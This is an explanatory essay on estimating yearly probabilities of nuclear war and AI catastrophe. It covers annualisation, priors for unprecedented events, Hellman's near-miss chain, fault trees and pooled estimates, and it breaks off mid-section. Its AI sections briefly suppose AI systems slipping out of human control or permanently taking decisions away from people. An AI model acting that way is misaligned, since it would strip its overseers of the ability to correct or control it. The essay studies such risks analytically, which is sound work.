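# Estimating and comparing the yearly probabilities of nuclear war and AI catastrophe

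## What is being estimated, and how a long-run chance becomes a yearly one

Governments, foundations and researchers who want to prevent global catastrophes have to choose which dangers to work on, and they often compare nuclear war with artificial intelligence (AI), usually by probability. Martin Hellman, an engineer who applied the methods of industrial risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, put the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year in a 2021 volume from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In surveys of AI researchers, the typical answer for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad has been 5%, with no date attached. The two figures can't be compared directly, because only the first is a yearly chance.

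Nobody can compare the 1% and the 5% from the numbers alone, because the 1% is a rate per year and the 5% is a total over an unstated period. The events also differ, since a nuclear war could leave nearly all of humanity alive, while the AI question is about outcomes from which humanity never recovers.

### Which events the numbers describe

*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) describes nuclear war as ranging from a single detonation in a remote area to a large-scale exchange. The broadest event to estimate is nuclear use, meaning any hostile detonation of a nuclear weapon, whatever the death toll. This includes a single weapon used on a battlefield and, unless the question rules it out, a terrorist's bomb. An exchange between great powers is a narrower event, but it isn't always worse than the events it excludes, such as a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which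 could kill millions.

Other studies set a minimum death toll. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked about incidents involving nuclear weapons that kill more than 10 million people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large forecasting tournament on global risks in 2022, asked separately about a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, about a nuclear catastrophe and about extinction. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, which today would be roughly 800 million people, or eighty times Williams and colleagues' threshold. It defined extinction as the end of humanity or a fall in population below 5,000.

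Blast, fire and radiation in a few large cities could kill 10 million people, but killing 800 million would probably require nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports one team's estimate that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. A rival team predicts much less soot and milder effects. The chance that a war that kills 10 million people would also reach the 10% threshold therefore depends partly on which climate modellers are right. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which nuclear war wipes out the species. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it is unlikely to do so directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

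The same forecasters' yearly estimates can differ about tenfold depending on which event they are asked about. In the 2022 tournament, one group's median answer works out at about 0.54% a year for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, according to *Nuclear weapons*, a review of published estimates by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. For the death of a tenth of humanity, Williams and colleagues put the same group's answers at between 0.05% and 0.06% a year.

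An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe depends first on which causes it counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes malicious use, such as a group using an AI system to help make a biological weapon, from malfunctions and from systemic risks such as labour-market disruption. Malfunctions include ordinary failures, which could cause accidents, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Any of these causes might produce a catastrophe with a countable death toll. The AI and nuclear totals can also overlap. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list military escalation among the ways AI could lead to global catastrophe, and a nuclear war that began that way would belong in both totals.

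Estimates of AI catastrophe also depend on what counts as the bad outcome. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses a common definition of existential risk: extinction, or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The second could happen without any deaths. If AI systems permanently took all important decisions away from people but kept all eight billion of them fed and housed, many researchers would call that an existential catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gave a probability for existential catastrophe by 2070 but noted that "permanent human disempowerment" seemed a less ambiguous event to forecast. The popular term p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will end in existential catastrophe, is looser still. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment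 and the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating it.

This makes a death toll an awkward common measure. A permanent loss of control that killed no one would count towards p(doom) but add nothing to the death toll. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed 50 million people would pass the 10-million mark, yet most people who quote a p(doom) would leave it out because humanity would recover. Here "AI catastrophe" means a catastrophe that AI causes through misuse, accident or loss of control, and each study's estimate has to be reported with that study's own threshold.

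### From a total to a yearly figure

The second mismatch, between yearly and cumulative probabilities, is easier to fix. A yearly probability, or hazard, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A cumulative probability is the chance that it happens at least once by a stated date.

Suppose the yearly probability is p and stays the same. The world gets through one year with probability 1 − p, and through n years in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The cumulative probability P is whatever remains:

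P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Solving for p gives the formula for annualising, that is, for turning a total into a yearly figure:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

In a 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, nuclear specialists gave a median probability of 5% for the period to 2045. With P = 0.05 and n = 21, the formula gives about 0.24% a year. Conversely, a yearly chance of 1% gives a cumulative probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over a century.

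Plain division works almost as well for small probabilities (5 divided by 21 is 0.238), but not for large ones. Scouras cites a physicist's estimate of a 20% yearly chance of nuclear terrorism against an American or European city. Over ten years, that comes to about 90%, whereas multiplying 20% by ten would give an impossible 200%. Low yearly probabilities also accumulate, as Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year becomes nearly 10% over a century.

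The same arithmetic shows what the missing date does to the comparison at the start.

| Period | Yearly chance if the total is 5% | Total if the yearly chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.7% | 3% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 5% |
| 10 years | 0.51% | 10% |
| 21 years | 0.24% | 19% |
| 50 years | 0.10% | 39% |
| 100 years | 0.05% | 63% |

A 5% chance of AI catastrophe is higher than a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war only if the whole 5% falls within about the next five years. Spread evenly over a century, it is about 0.05% a year, one-twentieth of the nuclear risk. Someone who quotes 5% without a date could mean either, or could mean a chance that can't be converted to a yearly one, such as "if we ever build very powerful AI, there is a 5% chance that it goes wrong".

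### How safe it is to assume a constant chance

Annualising a long-run chance assumes that every year is equally dangerous, but the risk of nuclear war varies from year to year. Scouras recounts that President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and quiet years must carry far less risk than that.

Even if the yearly chance varies, the probability of getting through a long period is the product of the yearly survival chances, so the order of good and bad years does not matter. A constant rate therefore works as a kind of average over calm and crisis, which gives the right total for the period even though it is wrong for almost any particular year. Using an average is reasonable because no one can tell which of the next fifty years will contain a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. Forecasters also seem to assume a roughly constant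 rate. The nuclear specialists in the 2022 tournament gave median answers of 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100 for the death of a tenth of humanity, and Williams and colleagues calculate that all three come to between 0.11% and 0.12% a year.

The average can still change over time, and Bunn lists reasons to think it has: the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and China has more than tripled its nuclear force. But arsenals and alliances change slowly, over years and decades, so last decade's rate is at least relevant to the next decade's.

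The assumption of a constant yearly chance fits AI poorly, because the danger depends on systems that change every year and, for the worst outcomes, on systems that do not exist yet. A 5% chance by 2100 works out to about 0.07% a year, but it would be strange to assign that figure to both 2027 and 2090, so a yearly figure for AI means little unless it specifies the year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of hazard. State hazard builds up with time spent in a dangerous condition, such as having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a new condition, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. Nuclear risk is mostly state hazard, so time is the natural unit for it. A large share of AI risk is step hazard, which in any year depends on how far the technology advances. One model, in *Agreements Have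 a Clock* (2026), puts three quarters of the hazard in the last three months of a period of rapid AI progress.

### What a probability of something unprecedented means

People ordinarily read a probability in one of two ways, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. The first is as a frequency, the share of cases in some class in which the event occurs. The second is as a degree of belief, which philosophers have traditionally measured by betting. A person who believes something to degree 5% regards 5 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the belief turns out true.

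Frequencies are a poor guide to the probability of events that have happened once or never. A fair coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1. A frequency also depends on which cases are counted. For nuclear war, the obvious starting point is a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a chosen class of comparable cases. Counting from January 1945 gives one war with nuclear weapons in about 82 years, or 1.2% a year, while counting from just after Nagasaki gives a rate of zero. Neither starting date is wrong. Human extinction through AI has no class of comparable cases, so a base rate can't be calculated for it.

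The remaining option is to interpret these probabilities as degrees of belief. Betting is a clumsy way to elicit beliefs about the end of the world, since no one would be left to collect. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats such probabilities as statements about what an assessor believes given the available knowledge, and notes that comparing them with coins or dice makes them easier to interpret. For example, a yearly chance of 1% is a little over a third of the chance of rolling a double six.

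Researchers disagree about whether such beliefs deserve any weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should give them none when making policy. They say that forecasters have only intuition to go on, because there are no comparable cases and no tested theory, and that a good record on other questions doesn't show that this intuition is reliable. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for a standard scoring rule to reliably show that the first forecaster is better.

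I find no good answer to that in the literature, but there are two replies to the conclusion.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk management ordinarily relies on imprecise and contested expert judgements, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Hellman adds that an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred is still useful if it can distinguish a failure rate of 1% a year from a rate of one in a hundred million a year. These arguments support using rough numbers to decide whether a risk deserves attention, but they give much less support to ranking two risks whose estimates are within a factor of ten of each other.

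Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a very small calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation gives one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a hundred thousand to the risk, ten times the calculated figure.

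Most of the numbers in this field come from expert elicitation, in which specialists give numerical judgements by a set procedure. Some studies also recruit superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range geopolitical forecasts. But Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for such skill concerns questions that resolve within one to six months.

### Medians and means

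Forecasters rarely agree, so someone has to combine their answers into one number. For rare catastrophes, most answers are close to zero and a few are much higher, so the choice of summary can change the result severalfold. If five people answer 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 18% and 50% for the period to 2045, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.9%. Over 21 years, these are equivalent to yearly probabilities of 0.24% and 0.77%.

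Williams and colleagues report medians because they are simple and a few extreme answers have little effect on them. But someone who considers all five forecasters equally likely to be right, and has to act on a single probability, should use the mean, which the 50% answer affects a great deal. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, because a few high values can make the mean high even when most plausible values are low.

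The order of averaging and converting also affects the result. Suppose the true yearly chance of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The mean is 1%, which the formula converts to 63% over a century. Converting each rate separately gives about 10% and 85%, which average to only 47%. The 63% figure is too high because each year of peace is evidence for the lower rate, so the yearly estimate should fall below 1% as peaceful years accumulate.

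## Counting nuclear near misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which gives 81 full years without nuclear use from the start of 1946 to the end of 2026. The simplest way to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear use is to work out which probabilities are consistent with that record.

Going 81 years without a nuclear war is strong evidence against a high yearly probability, but it does little to distinguish between lower ones. If the yearly probability were 10%, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would be 0.9^81, or about 1 in 5,000. At 1% it would be 44%, so the record would not be surprising. At 0.1% it would be 92%, and at 0.01% it would be 99%. Someone who started out thinking 1% and 0.01% equally likely would still give the higher rate a probability of 31% after accounting for the record, even though the two rates differ by a factor of a hundred.

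### Turning zero events into a number

Statisticians have standard ways to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every yearly chance between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then updates on the record. After s events in n years, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For no events in 81 years, that is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. Starting instead from the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on chances close to 0 or 100%, changes the formula to (s + ½)/(n + 1) and the estimate to 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of a best guess. The limit is the yearly chance at which n years without an event would have a probability of only 5%, which is roughly 3/n, or 3.7% for 81 years.

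Laplace's figure is about twice the Jeffreys figure only because the two start from different priors. With no events to count, the numerators in 1/83 and 0.5/82 come entirely from the prior, and the years without nuclear use affect only the denominators. Laplace's prior is also odd for this subject, since it implies that in January 1946 a sensible person would have put the chance of nuclear use that year at 50%. Someone who started at 1%, and gave that estimate the same weight as a hundred years of data, would now be at 0.55%.

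Counting 1945 as an event raises all of these figures.

| Method | No events in 81 years | One event in 82 years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple frequency | 0 | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 95% upper limit | 3.7% | 5.7% |

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) calculated a simple frequency of one in 72 years at the time of writing, but advised against using it. The United States built the first nuclear weapons during a world war, when no other country had any, so it had no retaliation to fear. Those conditions can't recur, which is a good reason to leave 1945 out of an estimate of war between nuclear-armed states. It is a weaker reason to leave it out of an estimate of nuclear use in general, because a nuclear-armed country could still attack one without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in 1945.

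### Hellman's coin and Hellman's chain

Hellman, whose estimate of 1% a year opened the comparison with AI, thinks that counting only wars ignores most of the evidence. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss, where heads means a nuclear war. Every toss has come up tails, which would suggest a strong bias towards tails if the coin had landed flat each time. The bias is probably weaker if the coin once stood on its edge and leaned both ways before it fell, as Hellman thinks it did during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

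The idea comes from engineering, and Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde. Concorde's tyres failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. Yet no Concorde crashed until July 2000, so judged by crashes alone it looked like the safest airliner in service. That month a tyre burst, the tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. An engineer could have estimated the risk beforehand by multiplying the known rates of the early steps by informed guesses at the probabilities of the later ones.

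Hellman first did this for nuclear war in 2008, and the course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) goes through the calculation step by step. Hellman considered only one trigger, a new crisis over Cuba.

| Step | Input | Yearly chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a major crisis over Cuba | 3 times in 50 years | 6% |
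| It does start one | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey in 1961, which helped cause the 1962 crisis; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and the later American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. If Hellman had found six events, the rate would have doubled to 12% a year, but the share that became crises would have halved to one in six, so the product would still have been 2%. The only historical fact that affects the result is that there was one Cuban crisis in fifty years. Hellman has since merged the two steps, arguing that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

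To estimate the chance that such a crisis turns nuclear, Hellman used the impressions of Kennedy and his advisers. Kennedy thought the odds of war were between one in three and even. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared he "might never live to see another Saturday night." McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later put the odds at about 1%, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled no real fear of a nuclear exchange. These views support a range from 1% to 50%. Hellman raised the bottom to 10% because Bundy and Dillon did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. (Hellman's 2021 chapter gives the 2008 range as 1% to 50%, but only a floor of 10% reproduces the 2008 result.) Using Bundy's 1% instead would lower the bottom of the final range from 0.02% to 0.002% a year.

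The last step is even less well supported. Hellman suspected that Kennedy had full-scale nuclear war in mind, because he told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone. If so, the calculation should stop one step earlier, at 0.2% to 1%, but Hellman applied the extra factor anyway to avoid seeming alarmist. Hellman also meant the result as a lower bound, because it leaves out every other way a war could start. He compared the risk to living among at least 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a catastrophic failure.

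The better-known figure of 1% a year comes from a quicker argument in Hellman's (2020) *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*. Hellman rules out 10% a year because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years. A rate of 0.1% seems too low to him because current policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, there would be about fifteen crises in that time, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. He therefore settles on 1% as the nearest power of ten, which covers rates from about 0.3% to 3%.

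The argument against 10% a year is strong, but the argument against 0.1% depends on the chance that a major crisis ends in nuclear war, the same disputed number that the chain depends on. If that chance is 10%, fifteen major crises have a 79% chance of producing at least one nuclear war. If it is Bundy's 1%, they have a 14% chance, and there is no reason to rule out 0.1% a year.

Estimates made with this method can also depend heavily on the mood at the time. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette about once every fifteen years, but was playing it once a year during the war in Ukraine. With a six-chamber revolver, the yearly risk would rise from 1.1% to 17%.

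### Fourteen routes and no total

A crisis over Cuba is only one way for a nuclear war to start. Baum and colleagues, who wrote their paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to cover all the important ones. They define nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, and they divide the routes to it according to what the attacker believes. A government may strike first on purpose because it feels threatened. Or it may believe, wrongly, that a nuclear attack on it has already begun, and launch what it takes to be a retaliation. The yearly rate of nuclear war is then

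λ = (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a deliberate first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to a launch)

Six of the model's fourteen scenarios involve a deliberate strike. The strike can grow out of a conventional war that a nuclear-armed state is fighting directly, a proxy war, or a crisis without fighting, and in each case the escalation can be intended or inadvertent. The other eight start from a mistaken belief, which might come from a faulty sensor, a misread military exercise, or a nuclear explosion that isn't an act of war, such as a terrorist's bomb. The scenarios overlap in practice. A crisis raises all four terms of the equation at once, and in 1962 the world came close to several of the scenarios within two weeks.

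Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents to go with the model, but they gave no total probability because they thought it would take too much guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. Getting a rate from the incidents would require judging how close each one came to nuclear war, and specialists disagree about whether any came close. Baum and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Patricia Lewis and others argue that many incidents came quite close, and a 2017 paper in which Bruno Tertrais argues that none has since the Second World War.

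The estimated yearly chance of nuclear war depends heavily on this disagreement. Sixty incidents in 72 years is about 0.83 a year. If the average incident had a 0.1% chance of becoming a nuclear war, the yearly chance was about 0.08%. If the average was 1%, the yearly chance was about 0.8%, and if it was 5%, about 4%.

A longer list of near misses is not by itself a reason for a higher estimate. Laplace's rule can be applied to incidents instead of years. If 60 incidents have led to no new war, the rule gives a chance of 1/62 per incident, or 1.3% a year. If historians found ten times as many incidents, the chance per incident would fall to 1/602, and the yearly figure would be 1.4%. Both yearly figures are almost exactly what the rule gives for 72 quiet years with no incidents. The list is informative only when someone can say how close the incidents came to war.

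### A fault tree for war by mistake

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quantified part of this model in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

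The tree follows the American warning procedure. When one sensor system picks up a possible launch, officers hold a Missile Display Conference to check it. If a second system seems to confirm the launch, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. American figures for 1977 to 1983 add up to about 1,000 Missile Display Conferences and six Threat Assessment Conferences. No American alarm is known to have led to a Missile Attack Conference. Barrett and colleagues assume that the Russian procedure is similar.

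They treat calm periods and crises separately. In calm periods, leaders would act on an alarm only if both satellites and radar supported it. In a crisis, leaders may act on a single alarm that nobody can explain in time. They take the yearly chance of a crisis from Hellman's figures, with 2% as the most likely value and 6% as the maximum, and assume that a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. They also include nuclear terrorism, which adds little. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values drawn from the plausible ranges.

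| When leaders might act on a false alarm | Mean | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 2% a year | 0.9% a year | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only during a crisis | 1% a year | 0.3% a year | 0.001% to 5% |

The intervals are very wide, and their upper ends depend heavily on how the model handles steps that have never happened. For the chance that a leader would launch on a serious false alarm, Barrett and colleagues start with Laplace's assumption that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. They knew of one alarm that had led a president to consider an immediate nuclear response, when Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. After one case without a launch, Laplace's formula gives an average of one in three. Few people who study nuclear decisions would choose that number, but there is almost no data to replace it with. Barrett and colleagues call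 this step a weak point and advise readers to put more weight on ranges and trends than on particular values.

Under the same formula, fewer past false alarms from early-warning systems would, oddly, raise the estimated danger of the next alarm, because there would be fewer examples of officers dismissing one. This partly cancels the benefit of having fewer alarms.

Barrett and colleagues found their result consistent with the historical record, but this is a weak test, because the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without such a war rule out only rates above about 8% a year. They also note that their median of 0.9% is close to Hellman's 1%, though Hellman's figure covers every cause of war and theirs covers only false alarms. This agreement provides less support than it appears to, because their model takes its rate of crises from Hellman. Anyone who pools nuclear estimates, as Luisa Rodriguez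 did, can therefore easily count the same evidence twice.

### What 1962 and 1983 are worth

A rough average yearly rate of nuclear use can be found by estimating the chance that each incident would have ended in nuclear use, adding up those chances, and dividing by the number of years. The result depends heavily on how close each incident is judged to have come. Over 81 years, Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban crisis alone adds between 0.4% and 0.6% a year, while Bundy's adds about 0.01%.

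Later information hasn't settled which of them was nearer the truth. On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Soviet forces shot down another spy plane over Cuba without the permission their orders required. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, the B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

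According to one account, the B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Other accounts say that Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky but that the crew never came close to firing. If the first account is right, Hellman considers a 25% chance of use reasonable, because one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. Spread over 81 years, that is 0.3% a year. If the other accounts are right, the chance is close to zero. So a third of Hellman's 1% estimate could depend on which account is right.

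Scouras thinks the incidents during the crisis could support either Kennedy's estimate or Bundy's. Neither man knew about the torpedo, but both could have allowed for the possibility of something like it, so it isn't clear that knowing would have changed their estimates.

The 1983 alarm is even harder to score because no political leader had to make a decision. In September that year, Soviet satellites mistakenly reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. Barrett and colleagues class it as an alarm of the middle kind that went no higher. War could have followed only if officers had passed the warning up as real and the Soviet leadership had then launched.

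Two people can reach very different estimates without either making an obvious mistake. Someone who gives even odds that officers would have passed the warning up, and then uses the fault tree's figure of one in three, gets a 17% chance of war, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the average yearly probability. Someone who gives a 10% chance that officers would have passed it up, and a 1% chance that the leadership would then have fired, gets 0.1%, which adds about 0.001 percentage points.

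Counting only these two incidents, the high figures for both years (50% and 17%) imply an average of about 0.8% a year, while the low figures (1% and 0.1%) imply 0.014%, about sixty times less.

### Secrecy, learning and luck

Any list of near misses is surely incomplete, because governments keep some incidents secret. The Soviet battlefield weapons on Cuba became public only in 1992, and the reports about the B-59 in 2002. The American warning command stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s. As with the ten-times-longer list, the secret incidents would mean the risk is higher than the known ones suggest only if they were closer calls, and there is no good way to find out whether they were.

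The incidents also affect one another. In *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, published in The Strategist, the international relations scholar Joseph Nye objected to the coin comparison. He argues that coin tosses are independent, but nuclear war was less likely in 1963 precisely because it had been more likely in 1962. If frightened governments become more careful, a near miss lowers the later risk, and a rate that includes 1962 is too high for the years after it. Hellman considered this. Only the first of the three Cuban events became a crisis, which could mean that governments had learned, but the fact that the other two happened at all suggests that they hadn't learned enough. Hellman assumed that these two considerations cancel out, which is a guess based on only three events.

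The incidents of 27 October 1962 were part of the same crisis and could have caused only one war between them, so adding up their separate chances overstates the total. But a false alarm that would be harmless in a quiet week could start a war during a crisis, so an average over all weeks understates the danger in the worst ones. The fault tree allows for this by treating crises separately, but it still assumes that crises and alarms arise independently. That assumption would be false if forces on high alert during a crisis set off more alarms.

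The deepest disagreement is over whether near misses show danger or working safeguards. Both readings are partly right, because in an incident that stops short of war, one barrier fails and the next one holds. Over seven years in the United States, officers dismissed all but six of about 1,000 first-stage alarms at the first check, and the remaining six at the second. This is good evidence that the early checks catch most errors, but very little evidence about what a president would do if an alarm got through, since the only known case of that happened in Russia in 1995. AI has no comparable set of alarms and outcomes to count.

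The comparison with Concorde fails here because engineers could use the records of other aircraft to estimate the chance that leaking fuel would catch fire. For the last steps to nuclear war, Hellman suggests looking at war games that ended badly and at conventional wars that deterrence failed to prevent, such as the First World War. This evidence is useful, but officers in a war game know that nobody will die, and the leaders of 1914 did not face nuclear retaliation.

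### Do survivors see too few disasters?

Some researchers think a more basic problem with the historical record is that only survivors can read it. If a nuclear war in 1962 had killed everyone, no one would be here to count the years without one. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that could leave no observers. Their examples are natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Baum and colleagues apply the idea to nuclear war, as a reason to think it is more likely than past frequencies suggest.

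A calculation supports the argument. Suppose that each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving any eruption. Then 50% of periods have no eruption, 5% have one that people survive, and 45% have one that kills everybody. Survivors looking back will find an eruption in only 5 out of every 55 periods, or one in eleven. The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the frequency they see.

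Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that the factor of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows that the chance of an eruption is 50% and wants to predict what survivors will find. But people who study the past know what they found and want to estimate the chance. If eruptions were that common and that deadly, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago, so its long survival is strong evidence for a lower rate. This lowers the estimate by as much as the correction for survivorship raises it, so over a long record the observed frequency is about right.

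Thomas illustrates the point with a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. If the dog stays silent through a long series of tosses, that suggests there were few heads. But once the owner has counted the heads, the silence is no further evidence about the coin. Similarly, once people have counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence of how often eruptions happen. Thomas adds that a Martian who watched Earth from safety, and could have seen it destroyed, should reach the same estimate as the people on Earth, because both have the same evidence.

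*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* gives an example closer to nuclear war. There are two kinds of world, equally likely at the start. A cold war has a 10% chance of ending in extinction in one kind and a 90% chance in the other. A billion people live before the cold war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. A person who finds that the cold war is over should be 90% confident that they live in the safer kind of world, because people are nine times as likely to find themselves in that position there. According to the shadow argument, the person should learn nothing about which kind of world it is.

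Thomas's reply rests on a contested step. Philosophers disagree about whether the number of people who will ever live should affect how someone reasons about chances, and Thomas holds that people should be able to reason about coins in the ordinary way without settling that question. The volcano also differs from the near misses, because Thomas assumes that people know how deadly an eruption is, whereas the deadliness of a nuclear incident is in dispute. But the principle still applies, because surviving 60 incidents is evidence about how dangerous they were. If each had carried an independent 10% chance of war, the world would have had about one chance in 550 of avoiding war.

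Even if Thomas is wrong, the anthropic shadow could hide only a war that left no one alive to record it. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which a nuclear war would do that, so in almost any history where one began in 1962 or 1983, there would still have been people to record it.

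## A pooled nuclear estimate and its use in 2022

Judgements about 1962 and 1983 alone can change the estimated yearly chance of nuclear war by a factor of sixty, so it makes sense to combine near misses with other evidence. Luisa Rodriguez tried this for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019). She estimated the chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1% a year, and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. In 2022, forecasters debated the second figure while trying to work out whether people should leave London.

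### How Rodriguez averaged the evidence

Rodriguez converted each estimate to a yearly probability and took a simple average, using four figures for the first result and three for the second.

| Input | Any nuclear war | US-Russian war |
|---|---|---|
| One nuclear war in 74 years | 1.4% | |
| 2008 survey: a nuclear war kills a million people by 2100 | 0.39% | |
| 2005 Lugar survey: a nuclear attack within five years | 2.09% | |
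| 2018 superforecasts: a state kills someone with a nuclear weapon before 2021 | 0.40% | 0.01% |
| Barrett and colleagues' fault tree: war by false alarm | | 0.9% |
| 2015 survey: a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia within 20 years | | 0.24% |
| Simple average | 1.07% | 0.38% |

The 0.01% comes from two forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a state would kill someone with a nuclear weapon before January 2021, and a 3% chance that, if this happened, someone would die in Russia. Multiplying the two gives 0.03% over about two and a half years. Rodriguez assumed that a war with the United States accounted for most of this probability.

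The Lugar survey affects the first average most. Without it, the average falls from 1.07% to 0.73%. Its respondents had given a 10% chance of an attack by 2009 and 20% by 2014, and no attack had happened by either date when Rodriguez used the survey. That is only weak evidence against their estimates, since events with a 20% chance usually don't happen.

The US-Russian average depends even more on one input. Without Barrett and colleagues' fault tree, it falls from 0.38% to 0.125%. They modelled only false alarms, but Rodriguez included their result because she expected accidents to account for most of the risk. She used their median, and their mean of 2% would have doubled the average to 0.75%. One reader of Rethink Priorities' post suggested adding Hellman's estimate of 1%, which would have raised the average from 0.38% to 0.54% but counted Hellman's rate of crises twice.

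Rodriguez said she took the simple average for lack of time, and that formal Bayesian updating would have been better. Several readers preferred the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. This gives 0.82% for any nuclear war and 0.13% for a US-Russian one. It also makes the superforecasters' 0.01% the most influential input to the US-Russian estimate. Leaving it out would raise the geometric mean from 0.13% to 0.46%, but the simple average only from 0.38% to 0.57%. The 0.13% therefore depends heavily on the single conditional forecast of 3% behind the superforecasters' figure.

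### The risk to a Londoner in March 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 10 March, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record in public competitions, published an estimate of the chance that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. The group collected forecasts from eight people, dropped the extremes and combined the rest using a geometric mean of odds.

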